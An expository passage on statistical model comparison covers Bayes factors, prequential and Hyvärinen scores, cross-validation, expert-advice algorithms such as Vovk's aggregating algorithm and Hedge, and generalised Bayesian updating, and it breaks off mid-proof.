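Bayesians compare two models by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, the Bayes factor. A model that says the coin is fair gives 1, 1, 0 a probability of 1/8, so the Bayes factor in its favour is 1.5. Its logarithm, 0.405, is the difference between the two models' prequential log scores. The Bayes factor is therefore meaningful even when neither model is true. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* that it then still compares how well the models predicted, though it can no longer update the odds that a model is correct.

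### Is the log score the only one?

*On the marginal likelihood and crossvalidation* (Fong and Holmes, 2020) starts from the principle that identical models should get the same score on the same data in any order, which suits data with no natural order, such as measurements on a hundred patients. The paper considers models that attach a loss l(θ; x) to each parameter value and update by a Gibbs posterior with learning rate w. Each prediction's score is the logarithm of the posterior average of g(l), where g is a continuous decreasing function. Fong and Holmes prove that, for every prior, the total does not depend on the order or grouping of the data only if g(l) = exp(−w l). With the log loss and w = 1, that total is the log marginal likelihood. The same cancellation for other losses matters for experts weighted by their past losses. The theorem covers only scores of this form. The Brier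 score of an averaged forecast has a different form, so ruling it out requires an example like the coin.

*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) derives the log score from another requirement, that a detailed forecast should receive the same total loss as a coarse forecast followed by a finer one. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.5 to a dry day, 0.3 to light rain and 0.2 to heavy rain, and it rains heavily. The log loss is 1.609. If the forecast is scored in stages, the loss is 0.693 for rain, which had probability 0.5, plus 0.916 for heavy rain given rain, which had probability 0.4, and the total is the same. A series of tosses is a special case in which the first toss is the coarse outcome.

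Fong and Holmes recommend their total, with exp(−w l) in place of the likelihood, to people who update with losses other than the log loss. McAlinn and Takanashi object that the total is not well-defined evidence for such losses. Adding a term to the loss that depends on the data but not on θ changes the total but not the posterior, so a comparison between models with different losses depends on an arbitrary choice of these terms. McAlinn and Takanashi prefer to score each successive prediction directly with a proper scoring rule. The added terms cannot affect that score, but with a rule like the Brier score the order of the data matters again.

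The log score cannot always be used. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) uses the energy score instead, because its forecasts mix a discrete part with a continuous one and the log score on new data is therefore not clearly defined.

### Cross-validation

Statisticians who don't use priors usually compare models by cross-validation, fitting each model to part of the data and scoring its predictions of the rest. In leave-p-out cross-validation, they hold out every set of p observations in turn and average the loss per held-out observation. Fong and Holmes prove that if the loss is the log score of the posterior prediction, the sum of these averages over every p from 1 to n is minus the log marginal likelihood.

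For two heads and a tail:

| Held out | Trained on | Average log loss per held-out toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 toss | 2 tosses | 0.924 |
| 2 tosses | 1 toss | 0.868 |
| 3 tosses | nothing | 0.693 |

The sum is 2.485, as before. The proof uses the fact that every ordering of the data gives the same total, so the average over all orderings equals that total too. In that average, the term for position i is the mean loss in predicting one observation from i − 1 others, which is a cross-validation score. With n observations there are 2^n − 1 possible test sets, too many to try one by one, but a single integral gives the sum.

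The last row of the table uses no training data, so it scores only the prior. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms in the sum come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available data. If an analyst chose a vague prior out of caution, these early predictions make the model's score much worse.

They illustrate this with 100 observations scattered around a straight line. The candidate models are a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and the curvature, the log losses are 158.8 for the constant, 156.3 for the line and 157.8 for the quadratic, so the line has the lowest loss. With a prior variance of 10,000, the losses on the same data are 158.8, 160.8 and 166.9, so the constant has the lowest loss.

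Their remedy is to train each model on part of the data before scoring starts. After training on 10 of the 100 observations, and with the loss rescaled to the full sample, the losses under the vaguest prior are 153.8, 150.9 and 152.3, so the line again has the lowest loss. The score then depends on which observations serve as training data, so Fong and Holmes average over many random splits. The choice is easier in a time series. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) describes the usual practice of dropping the first few terms of the sum, where the prior has the largest effect.

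### Priors that do not integrate to 1

The difficulty is worse when the prior is improper, meaning that its density has an infinite integral (a sense unrelated to proper scoring rules). For example, an empty kitchen scale might give readings that have a normal error with variance 1. Under model A, the readings are N(0, 1). Under model B, they are N(θ, 1), where θ is an unknown bias with constant prior density c over all its values.

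Model B's marginal likelihood for a single reading is c times the integral of a normal density. That integral is 1, so the marginal likelihood is c and the log loss is −ln c. The loss is 0 if c = 1 and 6.9 if c = 1/1000, and a flat prior does not determine c. The constant cancels in the posterior, so the forecasts from the second reading on are ordinary normal distributions. But the first reading's loss is still undefined, so the total loss and the Bayes factor are undefined too.

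A very wide proper prior causes much the same problem. Shao and colleagues give θ a normal prior with standard deviation σ_0 and show that the log score grows like ln σ_0, so making the prior ten times wider adds about 2.3 to the loss. An analyst can keep widening the prior until the Bayes factor favors virtually any other model.

*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, by Dawid and Monica Musio, keeps the improper prior and changes the score. The paper's main example is the Hyvärinen score. For a forecast with density q of a single number x it is

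S_H(x, q) = 2 (ln q)″(x) + ((ln q)′(x))²,

where the primes stand for derivatives with respect to x. If someone multiplies q by a constant c, ln q gains the constant ln c, whose derivatives are zero, so the score stays the same. Dawid and Musio call such a score homogeneous. For a normal forecast N(μ, σ²) the formula becomes

((x − μ)² − 2σ²)/σ⁴.

A forecast of N(20, 4) for tomorrow's temperature scores (9 − 8)/16 = 0.0625 if the outcome is 23, and −0.5 if it is 20. The score is proper, and as with the other losses, lower is better. Model B's first forecast is a flat density with zero derivatives, so it scores 0 for any value of c.

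### A sum by definition

Dawid and Musio judge a model by its prequential score. They could instead have scored the whole data vector at once, since the Hyvärinen score also has a version for joint densities, which sums the derivatives over all the coordinates. The choice makes a difference under the Hyvärinen score, but not under the log score.

Suppose the scale reads 0, 0 and 3. Model B forecasts N(0, 2) for the second reading and N(0, 1.5) for the third, scoring −1 and 2.67, so its total is 1.67. If the 3 comes first, the forecasts are N(3, 2) and N(1.5, 1.5), and the total is 0.92. The score of the whole vector is 2 in either order. One model and one set of readings therefore give three different scores. The prequential score is a sum only because Dawid and Musio define it as one. For the log score, the marginal likelihood is defined separately, and it is a theorem that the losses add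 up to its negative logarithm.

The vector score is easier to compute and does not depend on the order of the readings, but it has the serious fault that more readings may not reduce its error rate. With n readings whose average is Ȳ, Model A's vector score exceeds Model B's by nȲ² − 2, so the rule selects B whenever nȲ² is greater than 2. If the scale is unbiased, nȲ² is the square of a standard normal variable for every n, so the rule wrongly selects B about 16% of the time, even with a million readings. In this example the vector score is equivalent to Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which has the same fault.

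The prequential score penalises the extra parameter more heavily than the vector score does. Model B's forecast for reading i has variance i/(i − 1), slightly more than 1 because B estimates the bias from the earlier readings. The vector score is also a sum over the readings, but it multiplies each one-step score by this variance. Although the factor approaches 1, the two totals keep moving apart. Whichever model is true, the differences have expected values of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to roughly ln n. After 1,000 readings, B's extra penalty is about 6.5. If A is true, B gets the better score only if nȲ² exceeds about 8.5, which happens roughly 0.4% of the time, and this probability goes to zero as n grows. If the scale has a bias θ, the score moves in B's favour by about nθ², which soon far exceeds the penalty.

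Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the score's dependence on order may be undesirable for data without a natural order. The order matters less in large samples, because under their conditions the score divided by n converges to the same limit in any order. For small samples, they suggest using a random ordering or averaging over several, which takes more computing.

### What the consistency results assume

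A method of choosing models is consistent if it eventually settles on the true one. Dawid and Musio first give a general argument for consistency. If P is the true distribution and Q a rival, Q's total score minus P's splits into a trend and noise. The trend adds up the expected extra loss each day from using Q's forecast instead of P's, which is never negative because the scoring rule is proper. The noise is a martingale. If the trend outgrows the noise, P's total score eventually falls below Q's and stays there.

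For the trend to grow without limit, they assume that P and Q could be told apart with certainty from an infinite record. The two coin forecasters of the previous section, who say 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.4/i, fail this condition. They also assume that each day's expected extra loss is at least a fixed multiple of a standard measure of distance between the two forecasts. To limit the noise, they assume, for example, that the daily score differences are all of similar size, which keeps the noise not much larger than √n while the trend grows like n. The conclusion applies to a finite list of models, and to almost every parameter value where the prior density is positive.

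Dawid and Musio's detailed results are for normal linear models with explanatory variables that behave like a random sample. When two models of different sizes are both true, the smaller one scores better by a margin that grows like ln n. When the smaller model is false, it can still score better than the true one if the sum of its squared errors in the mean grows more slowly than a certain multiple of ln n. The Bayes factor would select the true model as long as this sum grows to infinity, however slowly. For models with unknown variance, they describe part of their analysis as "indicative, rather than fully rigorous".

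Shao and colleagues prove consistency for a wider class of models, including those in which the observations depend on a hidden process. Their assumptions, which they admit are strong, include smooth densities and a posterior that concentrates on a single parameter value. They offer only a conjecture for the case where both models are true and one contains the other.

If both models are wrong, the log score and the Hyvärinen score may favour different ones. Shao and colleagues generated 1,000 observations from N(4, 3) and compared a model with unknown mean and variance 1 against a model with mean 0 and unknown variance. The log score favoured the first model and the Hyvärinen score favoured the second. They would still disagree with more data, because the two scores measure distance from the true distribution differently.

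### The 2015 discussion

Katzfuss and Bhattacharya (2015) observe in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* that a proper scoring rule remains proper when multiplied by any positive constant, so the size of a difference in scores depends on the scale chosen. Exponentiating a difference of 2 to get odds gives 7.4 to 1. If the score is first multiplied by 3, the odds become about 400 to 1, and if it is divided by 10, they become 1.2 to 1. This is the learning-rate problem of Gibbs posteriors, applied to whole models.

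In *Rejoinder*, Dawid and Musio (2015) agree that this is a problem and doubt that the score can yield anything like a Bayes factor. For a length, the Hyvärinen score has units of one over length squared, so its value depends on the unit of measurement. Changing the unit doesn't change the ranking of the models, which is all their method uses. A user therefore learns which model has predicted better but gets no scale for how much better.

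Hans and Peruggia (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, tested how sensitive the Hyvärinen score is to outliers. They simulated 100 series of 101 values from a model in which each value is half the previous one plus noise of variance 1. The rival model used a tenth of the previous value and noise of variance 4. Both the log score and the Hyvärinen score chose the true model every time. When they added 7 to the 50th value of every series, both scores chose the true model in 50 series and the rival in 10. In the other 40, the log score chose the true model and the Hyvärinen score chose the rival.

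The cause is the σ⁴ in the formula. The log score divides a squared error by the variance, and the Hyvärinen score divides it by the variance squared, so the Hyvärinen score penalizes a large error far more heavily in a model with small variance, relative to its rival. Without the outlier, the true model's average lead over the 100 forecasts is about 34 under the log score and 58 under the Hyvärinen score. The outlier affects two forecasts, its own and the next one, and on average these reduce the true model's lead by about 24 under the log score and 58 under the Hyvärinen score. The Hyvärinen score therefore favors the true model only about half the time.

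Dawid and Musio accept that homogeneous scores are less robust than some other rules, and that coping with improper priors may conflict with protecting against outliers. Hans and Peruggia also asked why one should choose the model with the lower total score rather than require a minimum lead. Dawid and Musio replied that it seems natural to choose the model that has predicted best so far, and that the consistency results would still hold with any other fixed threshold.

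The third comment, *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (Grazian, Masiani and Robert, 2015), questioned the choice of score. A great many scores are possible, and transforming the data, for instance by taking logarithms, can change how the Hyvärinen score ranks the models. The score also cannot be applied to some models, such as the Laplace distribution, whose density has a kink where the derivative does not exist. In simulations with data from a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail, the method often failed to rank the Pareto model above a normal one, while the Bayes factor always ranked them correctly.

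Dawid and Musio concede most of this. They note that the log score is essentially the only rule whose comparisons between models don't change when the data are transformed, and they give no definite advice on which transformation to use. They have a better answer on the choice of score. Every decision problem has its own proper scoring rule, the loss from acting on the forecast, so a user with a particular decision in mind should use that rule. But such a rule will not usually be homogeneous, so it loses the advantage of the Hyvärinen score.

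In 1,000 simulated repetitions with normal linear models, Grazian and colleagues found that even the vector score always chose the right model, a better result than the theory predicts. Dawid and Musio called this puzzling, which is understandable given the 16% error rate in the example of the scale. Grazian and colleagues also reported that the difference in scores grew about four times more slowly than the log Bayes factor, but this comparison means little because multiplying the score by a positive constant doesn't change which model it favors.

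### Counts

The Hyvärinen score needs derivatives, so it cannot be used for counts. Dawid, Musio and Columbu (2017), in *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data*, replace it with a score built from ratios of neighbouring probabilities, p(x + 1)/p(x), so that an arbitrary constant multiplying p cancels. For a Poisson forecast with mean λ, the version they use in simulations reduces to λ²/2 − λx. Its expected value is lowest when λ is the true mean, as a proper rule requires.

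They generated counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 10, and then from a negative binomial distribution with mean 9 and the same variance. In each case they subtracted the right model's prequential score from the wrong model's. The difference, averaged over 100 series, rose in a straight line, as consistency would lead one to expect. But single series varied a great deal, and even after 1,000 observations there was an appreciable chance of preferring the wrong model.

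### Stopping when the scores are far enough apart

A user who compares running totals every day needs to know when a lead is large enough to act on. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, turn the lead of a method P over a benchmark Q into

C_n = exp(ω × (total loss of Q − total loss of P)),

where ω is a positive number. They choose P if C_n rises above an upper limit, choose Q if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise wait for more data. Since C_n uses only forecasts and outcomes, it satisfies the weak prequential principle.

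For the log score with ω = 1, C_n is the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q gave to the data. If P and Q are Bayesian models, this ratio is a Bayes factor. When Q's forecasts are correct, the expected value of C_n is at most 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that C_n ever reaches 9, for example, to 1/9. A non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under a hypothesis is called an e-variable, so C_n is an e-variable, as is Statistician's capital in the betting game.

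With other scores this depends on ω. Suppose Q forecasts heads with probability 0.5 and P with probability 0.6, the coin is fair, and forecasts are scored by the Brier score. Each toss multiplies C_n by exp(0.09ω) for heads and exp(−0.11ω) for tails. At ω = 1 the expected factor is 0.995, which is safe. At ω = 3 it is 1.014, so over 100 tosses the expected evidence against Q, whose forecast is exactly right, grows to about 4.2. The largest safe ω in this example is about 2. Frazier and Poskitt prove that such a limit exists quite generally, but it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. In practice they try ω = 1/4, 1/2 and 1, check on earlier data that the results look similar, and average them. This informal check can't guarantee that all three values are small enough.

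In simulations, they compared the method with the Diebold–Mariano test, the most common test of whether two forecasters have the same average loss. In one experiment, Q assumed that a series wanders without returning to any level, while P allowed it to drift back towards its mean. When P was right, the sequential method chose P in 95% of 1,000 simulated series, based on the squared errors of 100 forecasts from each. The Diebold–Mariano test chose P in 81%, although it used 500 forecasts from each. When Q was right, the sequential method wrongly chose P in 1% of series. But in an experiment on combining forecasts, the two methods detected the better combination about equally often, in 47% and 46% of series.

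The hypothesis that Q is at least as good requires slightly more than a lower expected loss at every time step. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) argue that hypotheses of this kind are often too strong to be interesting. Rejecting one may only show that P was better at some time step, which is hardly surprising for two unrelated forecasters. They instead test which forecaster has the lower expected loss on average up to the present, without assuming that the series behaves the same way throughout. Their main method needs a bounded score such as the Brier score.

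One method for comparing forecasters was applied to forecasts of 25,165 Major League Baseball games between 2010 and 2019, from the website FiveThirtyEight and from Las Vegas betting odds. After every game, the method gives an interval for the average difference between the two sources' Brier scores. There is a 95% probability that all of the intervals are correct, so the user can check them as often as they like. From about the 10,000th game, the intervals favoured the Las Vegas odds.

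## A group of experts weighted by their past losses

The hypotheses in a Bayesian model could be replaced by people. Suppose N weather forecasters each state a probability of rain every morning, and a learner reads all of their forecasts before stating its own. The learner wants its total loss to be close to that of the forecaster who turns out to be best. Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice. They call the forecasters experts, regardless of skill, and define regret as the learner's total loss minus the best expert's.

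The theory makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. In *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs*, Adamskiy, Bellotti and colleagues (2017) ask for guarantees that hold for every series of outcomes and whatever the experts forecast. In his conversation with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid contrasts this worst-case analysis, which uses no distribution at all, with two other approaches. Classical statisticians believe their model, while others use a model to produce forecasts but judge the forecasts without assuming that the model is right.

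### From total losses to a sum over days

Let l_{t,k} be expert k's loss on day t, and L_k the expert's total loss after T days. Each of the N experts has a starting weight p_k, usually 1/N. Its weight from then on is proportional to p_k exp(−η × expert k's total loss so far). These weights form the Gibbs posterior, with experts in place of parameter values.

Write Z_t for the sum over experts of p_k exp(−η × expert k's loss up to day t), with Z_0 = 1. Dividing each term of Z_{t−1} by Z_{t−1} gives the weights before day t. The average of exp(−η l_{t,k}) under these weights is therefore Z_t/Z_{t−1}. As with the marginal likelihoods of a Bayesian model, only the last Z survives in the product of these ratios, so

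−ln Σ_k p_k exp(−η L_k) = Σ_t −ln E_t[exp(−η l_{t,k})],

where E_t is the average under the weights before day t. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, describe this as a generalisation of the chain rule of probability. It holds for any loss.

The left side depends only on each expert's total loss, which is the sum of its daily losses. Because the experts' losses are additive, the right side is also a sum over days, but each of its terms depends on the current weights, which represent current beliefs.

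For example, suppose one expert always gives probability 0.8 to the outcome 1 and another always gives it 0.4. They start with equal weights, the outcomes are 1 and then 0, the loss is the log loss, and η = 1. The weighted average probability of the first outcome is 0.6. The weights then become 2/3 and 1/3, so the weighted average probability of the second outcome is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1/3. The product of these two averages is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The experts gave the whole series probabilities of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which also average 0.2.

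Dividing a day's term by η gives that day's mixed loss, which De Rooij and colleagues call the "mix loss". With squared loss and η = 2, the mixed losses in the example are 0.175 and 0.419, for a total of 0.594. If the 0 comes first, they are 0.344 and 0.249, and the total is again 0.594. The order doesn't affect the total here because each expert repeats the same forecast. If the experts learned from the past, the order could affect the total, but the identity would still hold for the order that occurred.

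The identity requires a constant η. It also requires exact weights, which often can't be computed when the experts are the values of a continuous parameter. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) gives the same identity for an exact Gibbs posterior, with an integral in place of the sum over experts.

### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

The total mixed loss is never much larger than the best expert's loss. Keeping only expert k's term in the sum on the left makes the sum smaller and its negative logarithm larger. The total mixed loss is therefore at most L_k + (1/η) ln(1/p_k), or L_k + (ln N)/η with equal starting weights.

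But the mixed loss is a number computed from the weights, and the learner has to pay for an actual forecast. Vovk's aggregating algorithm looks for a forecast that is at least as cheap. Each day the learner

1. calculates what the mixed loss would be after each possible outcome,
2. states a forecast whose loss is no greater than that, whichever outcome occurs, and
3. multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × the expert's loss) once the outcome is known.

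A loss is η-mixable if step 2 is possible for any set of expert forecasts and any weights. For such a loss, the learner's regret is at most (ln N)/η, no matter how long the series is.

Under the log loss with η = 1, the loss of the weighted average of the experts' forecasts equals the mixed loss, as in the Bayesian case.

Under squared loss, the average forecast can lose more than the mixed loss. In the example with η = 2, the mixed loss on the first day is 0.175 if the outcome is 1 and 0.344 if it is 0. The average forecast, 0.6, loses 0.36 if the outcome is 0, which exceeds the mixed loss. A forecast between 0.582 and 0.587 loses no more than the mixed loss for either outcome. *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives a formula for choosing a forecast in this range. For outcomes of 0 and 1 and η = 2, the formula adds 1/2 to half the difference between the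 mixed losses for outcomes 0 and 1, which gives 0.585. On the second day it gives 0.645. The learner's total loss is then 0.588, against 0.52 for the better expert and a guaranteed maximum of 0.867.

With a larger η, step 2 can become impossible. If η = 3 and two equally weighted experts forecast 0.4 and 0.6, the mixed loss is 0.245 after either outcome. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 after either outcome, and any other forecast has a larger loss after one of them. For squared loss on 0 and 1, the largest η for which step 2 is always possible is 2.

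### The price of sixteen experts

The bound for N = 16 depends on the loss and on how the learner combines the forecasts:

| Loss | Learner's forecast | η | Maximum regret with 16 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Weighted average | 1 | 2.77 |
| Squared | Aggregating algorithm | 2 | 1.39 |
| Squared | Weighted average | 1/2 | 5.55 |

The last row comes from *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (2026), which proves a bound of 2 ln N for the weighted average. The proof relies on exp-concavity, the special case of mixability in which the learner can predict with the weighted average itself. Predicting this way requires a smaller η, which makes the bound four times as large.

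The log loss and squared loss have different scales, so the bounds of 2.77 and 1.39 do not show that forecasting is easier under squared loss. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 under the log loss and 0.25 under squared loss, so the bounds equal the total loss from 4 days of such forecasts under the log loss and about 5.5 days under squared loss. The scale of squared loss also varies between authors. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the loss when there are two. Doubling a loss halves the largest workable η, as *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) explains, so their η is 1.

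No learner can guarantee a regret of less than ln 16 under the log loss. Suppose each of the 16 experts is certain of a different pattern of rain over four days. One of them will be right every day and have a loss of zero. The learner's forecasts imply probabilities for the 16 patterns that add up to 1, so at least one pattern has a probability of 1/16 or less. If that pattern occurs, the learner's regret is at least ln 16.

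Vovk proved that (ln N)/η is optimal more generally. According to *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014), his proof requires the number of experts to grow roughly exponentially with the number of steps. Vovk and Zhdanov include a proof by Chris Watkins that works for any number of experts.

These are worst cases, and the learner does better when several experts are good. De Rooij and colleagues show that the total mixed loss exceeds any weighted average of the experts' total losses by at most 1/η times the KL divergence of those weights from the starting weights. If 4 of the 16 experts are tied for best, the maximum regret under squared loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

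Vovk and Zhdanov tried the algorithm on 6,473 English football matches, with eight bookmakers as the experts. They converted each bookmaker's odds into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. The best bookmaker changed over time and one was clearly worse than the rest, but the algorithm's total loss stayed close to the best total throughout. Its regret over all three seasons was guaranteed to be at most ln 8, or about 2.08. For 10,087 tennis matches with four bookmakers, they describe the bound as "rather tight".

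### Forecasts in packs

The identity also holds if a whole week counts as one step, but the learner may no longer be able to match the mixed loss. Adamskiy and colleagues study house sales recorded only by month, so the learner must predict all of a month's prices before seeing any of them. They prove that if outcomes arrive in packs of K, the guarantee for a mixable loss becomes K(ln N)/η. They also prove that, under mild conditions, this guarantee cannot be improved for equal starting weights. With 16 experts, squared loss and packs of seven, the maximum regret rises from 1.39 to 9.70.

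The log loss shows why. Suppose one expert is certain that Saturday and Sunday will both be rainy, and another is certain that both will be dry. A joint forecast can give each of these two outcomes a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2 if either occurs. Separate forecasts of 1/2 for each day give each outcome a probability of only 1/4, for a loss of 2 ln 2, because they cannot represent the dependence between the days.

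Dawid's theory also depends on one-step-ahead forecasts. He told Vovk and Shafer that predicting a week ahead is an important problem, "but I don't know what to do with it".

### Losses that are not mixable

The absolute loss |p − x| is not mixable for any η. Suppose two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1. Whichever outcome occurs, one expert has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so the mixed loss is below 1/2 for every positive η (0.38 for η = 1). But a learner who forecasts p has a loss of p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. These two losses add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, which exceeds the mixed loss.

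The learner can still forecast the weighted average and incur the weighted average of the experts' losses. This method, called Hedge, also works for decisions that cannot be averaged, such as whether to carry an umbrella. The learner then follows an expert drawn at random according to the weights, and its expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average loss exceeds the mixed loss by at most η/8 a day. The regret is therefore at most

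(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Increasing η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √(T ln N/2). With 16 experts and 1,000 days, η is 0.149 and the maximum regret is 37.2. Quadrupling the number of days only doubles the maximum regret, so the maximum per day shrinks towards zero.

*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) cites Vovk's proof that any guarantee must grow with T unless the loss is mixable. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a construction in which a coin toss decides whether each expert's loss on each day is 0 or 1. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2, while the luckiest expert does better. For large T and N the difference approaches √(T ln N/2), the same as the guarantee. With 16 experts and 1,000 days, the difference is about 28 and the guarantee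 is about 37, so the best possible guarantee lies between those two numbers.

Finding the exact optimum is hard. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) studies long games against an adversary who decides which experts do well. An earlier conjecture was that the adversary should rank the experts and toss a coin to decide whether the odd or the even ranks gain. This strategy is optimal for up to four experts, and a different fixed pattern is optimal for five, but Calder and Drenska prove that no fixed pattern is optimal for six or more. For games that end at a random time, they also prove an upper limit on the optimal regret that is about 11% lower than the one from exponential weights, and show that the new limit becomes exact as the number of experts grows.

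In practice the learner may not know T, and the worst case may not happen. De Rooij and colleagues compare two series of 1,000 days with two experts, whose losses mostly alternate between 0 and 1. In the first series, the current leader always does badly the next day. A learner who puts all the weight on the leader (an infinite η) has a regret of about 500, while an η below 0.01 makes the regret negligible. In the second series, a small change at the start keeps one expert ahead, and the same learner has a regret of only 1/2. Their AdaHedge method lowers η as the differences between average and mixed loss accumulate. Because η changes, the mixed losses no longer add up to the expression on the left of the identity, but their sum is at most what it would have been if the learner had used the final η from the start.

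### One forecast for several losses

The weights depend on the loss, so the learner has to know which loss matters. This is a problem when the same forecast goes to farmers and airlines, who may have different losses. Earlier work had shown that for any finite list of mixable proper losses, such as the log loss and squared loss, one learner can keep its regret under every loss on the list below a limit that does not grow with T. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) prove in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* that a single series of forecasts can also cover all mixable proper losses at once, but with regret that grows roughly like the cube root of T.

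No learner can guarantee low regret under every bounded proper loss, even with only two experts. Suppose a public signal x arrives each day, and one expert forecasts x while the other forecasts x + 1/4. For every learner, there is a series of signals and outcomes, and a proper loss between 0 and 1, for which the expected regret after T days is at least T/12, or 100 after 1,200 days. This is because a proper loss can jump at any threshold, just as the umbrella loss changes its recommended act at 0.25. For any learner, some threshold can separate one expert's good forecasts from the learner's bad ones. A good record under the log loss therefore does not guarantee a good record for every decision that people base on the forecasts.

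### What the learner's record depends on

Regret satisfies the weak prequential principle because it depends only on the learner's forecasts, the experts' forecasts and the outcomes. Updating the weights requires no other information about the experts either. If Anna and Ben, who issued the same forecasts for different reasons, started with equal weights, their weights would stay equal until they issued different forecasts and an outcome arrived. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that in settings like this "the prequential principle isn't a principle, because you can't avoid it". Without a model, there is nothing but the outcomes to compare the forecasts with.

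The guarantees also satisfy the strong principle. They hold for every series of outcomes, so they hold whatever joint distribution produced the forecasts and the outcomes, including one in which the weather depends on the learner's forecast.

However, regret is calculated from the outcomes that actually occurred. If the learner's forecast of a bank failure causes customers to withdraw their money and the bank fails, an expert who predicted that it would survive will have a large loss, even if the bank would have survived had the learner followed that expert. Regret still correctly compares the forecasts with the outcomes, but it does not measure what the learner would have gained by following a different expert. Regret can also be low because the experts are poor. If all 16 forecast 0.5 every day, the learner will too, and its regret will be zero even though it has no skill.

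## A loss assigned to each parameter value: generalised Bayes

The exponential weights that rank experts by their past losses can also be used to revise beliefs about an unknown quantity. Bissiri and colleagues developed this method in a paper published in 2016. They wanted to show that someone with a prior and a loss, but no likelihood, still has only one coherent way to update. Most later authors call the method generalised Bayes.

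### Beliefs about a median

Suppose we want to know a town's median noon temperature in July. A standard Bayesian analysis needs a family of distributions for the temperatures and a prior over the whole family, although the question is about one number. Bissiri and colleagues define that number directly as the value θ_0 that minimises the expected loss |θ − x| when x comes from the true but unknown distribution, so the prior only has to express beliefs about θ_0. They argue that some update must exist, because the analyst has beliefs about a well-defined quantity and then learns something about it.

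Suppose the noon readings are 13, 14 and 20 °C, and the median can only be 14 or 16 °C. The total absolute loss is 1 + 0 + 6 = 7 for 14 °C and 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 for 16 °C. With an even prior and η = 1, the Gibbs posterior odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of 14 °C.

A loss can also represent information that is not a measurement. Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, consider an expert who remarks that θ is close to zero. A Bayesian would need the probability of that remark under each value of θ. Bissiri and Walker instead give the remark a loss such as wθ², where w is a positive weight, and add it to the other losses. The result is the same whether the expert speaks before or after the data arrive.

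### Deriving the Gibbs posterior

Bissiri and colleagues treat the new distribution ν as a decision that balances expected loss against the KL penalty for moving away from the prior π. With a learning rate η, the quantity to minimise is

E_ν[L(θ)] + (1/η) KL(ν‖π),

where E_ν is the average under ν. To find the minimum, let Z be the average of exp(−ηL(θ)) under the prior, and write the Gibbs posterior as ν*(θ) = π(θ) exp(−ηL(θ))/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

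L(θ) = (1/η) [ln π(θ) − ln ν*(θ) − ln Z].

Substituting this for L(θ) makes the prior cancel, which leaves

(1/η) KL(ν‖ν*) − (1/η) ln Z.

Only the first term depends on ν. It is zero when ν = ν* and positive otherwise, so the Gibbs posterior ν* is the unique minimiser. The proof works only if Z is finite and positive. The minimum, −(1/η) ln Z, is the total mixed loss from the theory of expert advice.

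This derivation assumes the KL penalty. A different penalty would give a different update, so the case for the Gibbs posterior depends on the reasons for choosing KL.

### Why the penalty must be KL

The reason that Bissiri and colleagues give is order-coherence. They compare penalties of the form

D_g(ν, π) = the average, under π, of g(ν(θ)/π(θ)),

where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. These are the g-divergences. The choice g(x) = x ln x gives KL(ν‖π), and g(x) = (x − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. They prove that if the loss is additive, and updating in stages must match updating at once for every prior and every loss, the only g-divergence that works is KL, up to a positive multiple.

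Two parameter values are enough for the proof. Let the prior weight on θ_1 be p_0, so that θ_2 has weight 1 − p_0, and let ν put weight p on θ_1. If l_1 and l_2 are the losses of the two values, the total to minimise is

p l_1 + (1 − p) l_2 + p_0 g(p/p_0) + (1 − p_0) g((1 − p)/(1 − p_0)).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives a condition that involves only the loss difference d = l_1 − l_2:

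g′(p/p_0) − g′((1 − p)/(1 − p_0)) = −d.

The rest of the argument applies this condition three times.

1. The first block of data has loss difference d_1 and moves the weight from p_0 to p_1. Hence g′(p_1/p_0) − g′((1 − p_1)/(1 − p_0)) = −d_1.
2. The second block has loss difference d_2. With p_1 as the new prior, it moves the weight to p_2, so g′(p_2/p_1) − g′((1 − p_2)/(1 − p_1)) = −d_2.
3. A single update on both blocks has loss difference d_1 + d_2, because the loss is additive. Order-coherence requires it to end at p_2 as well, so g′(p_2/p_0) − g′((1 − p_2)/(1 − p_0)) = −(d_1 + d_2).
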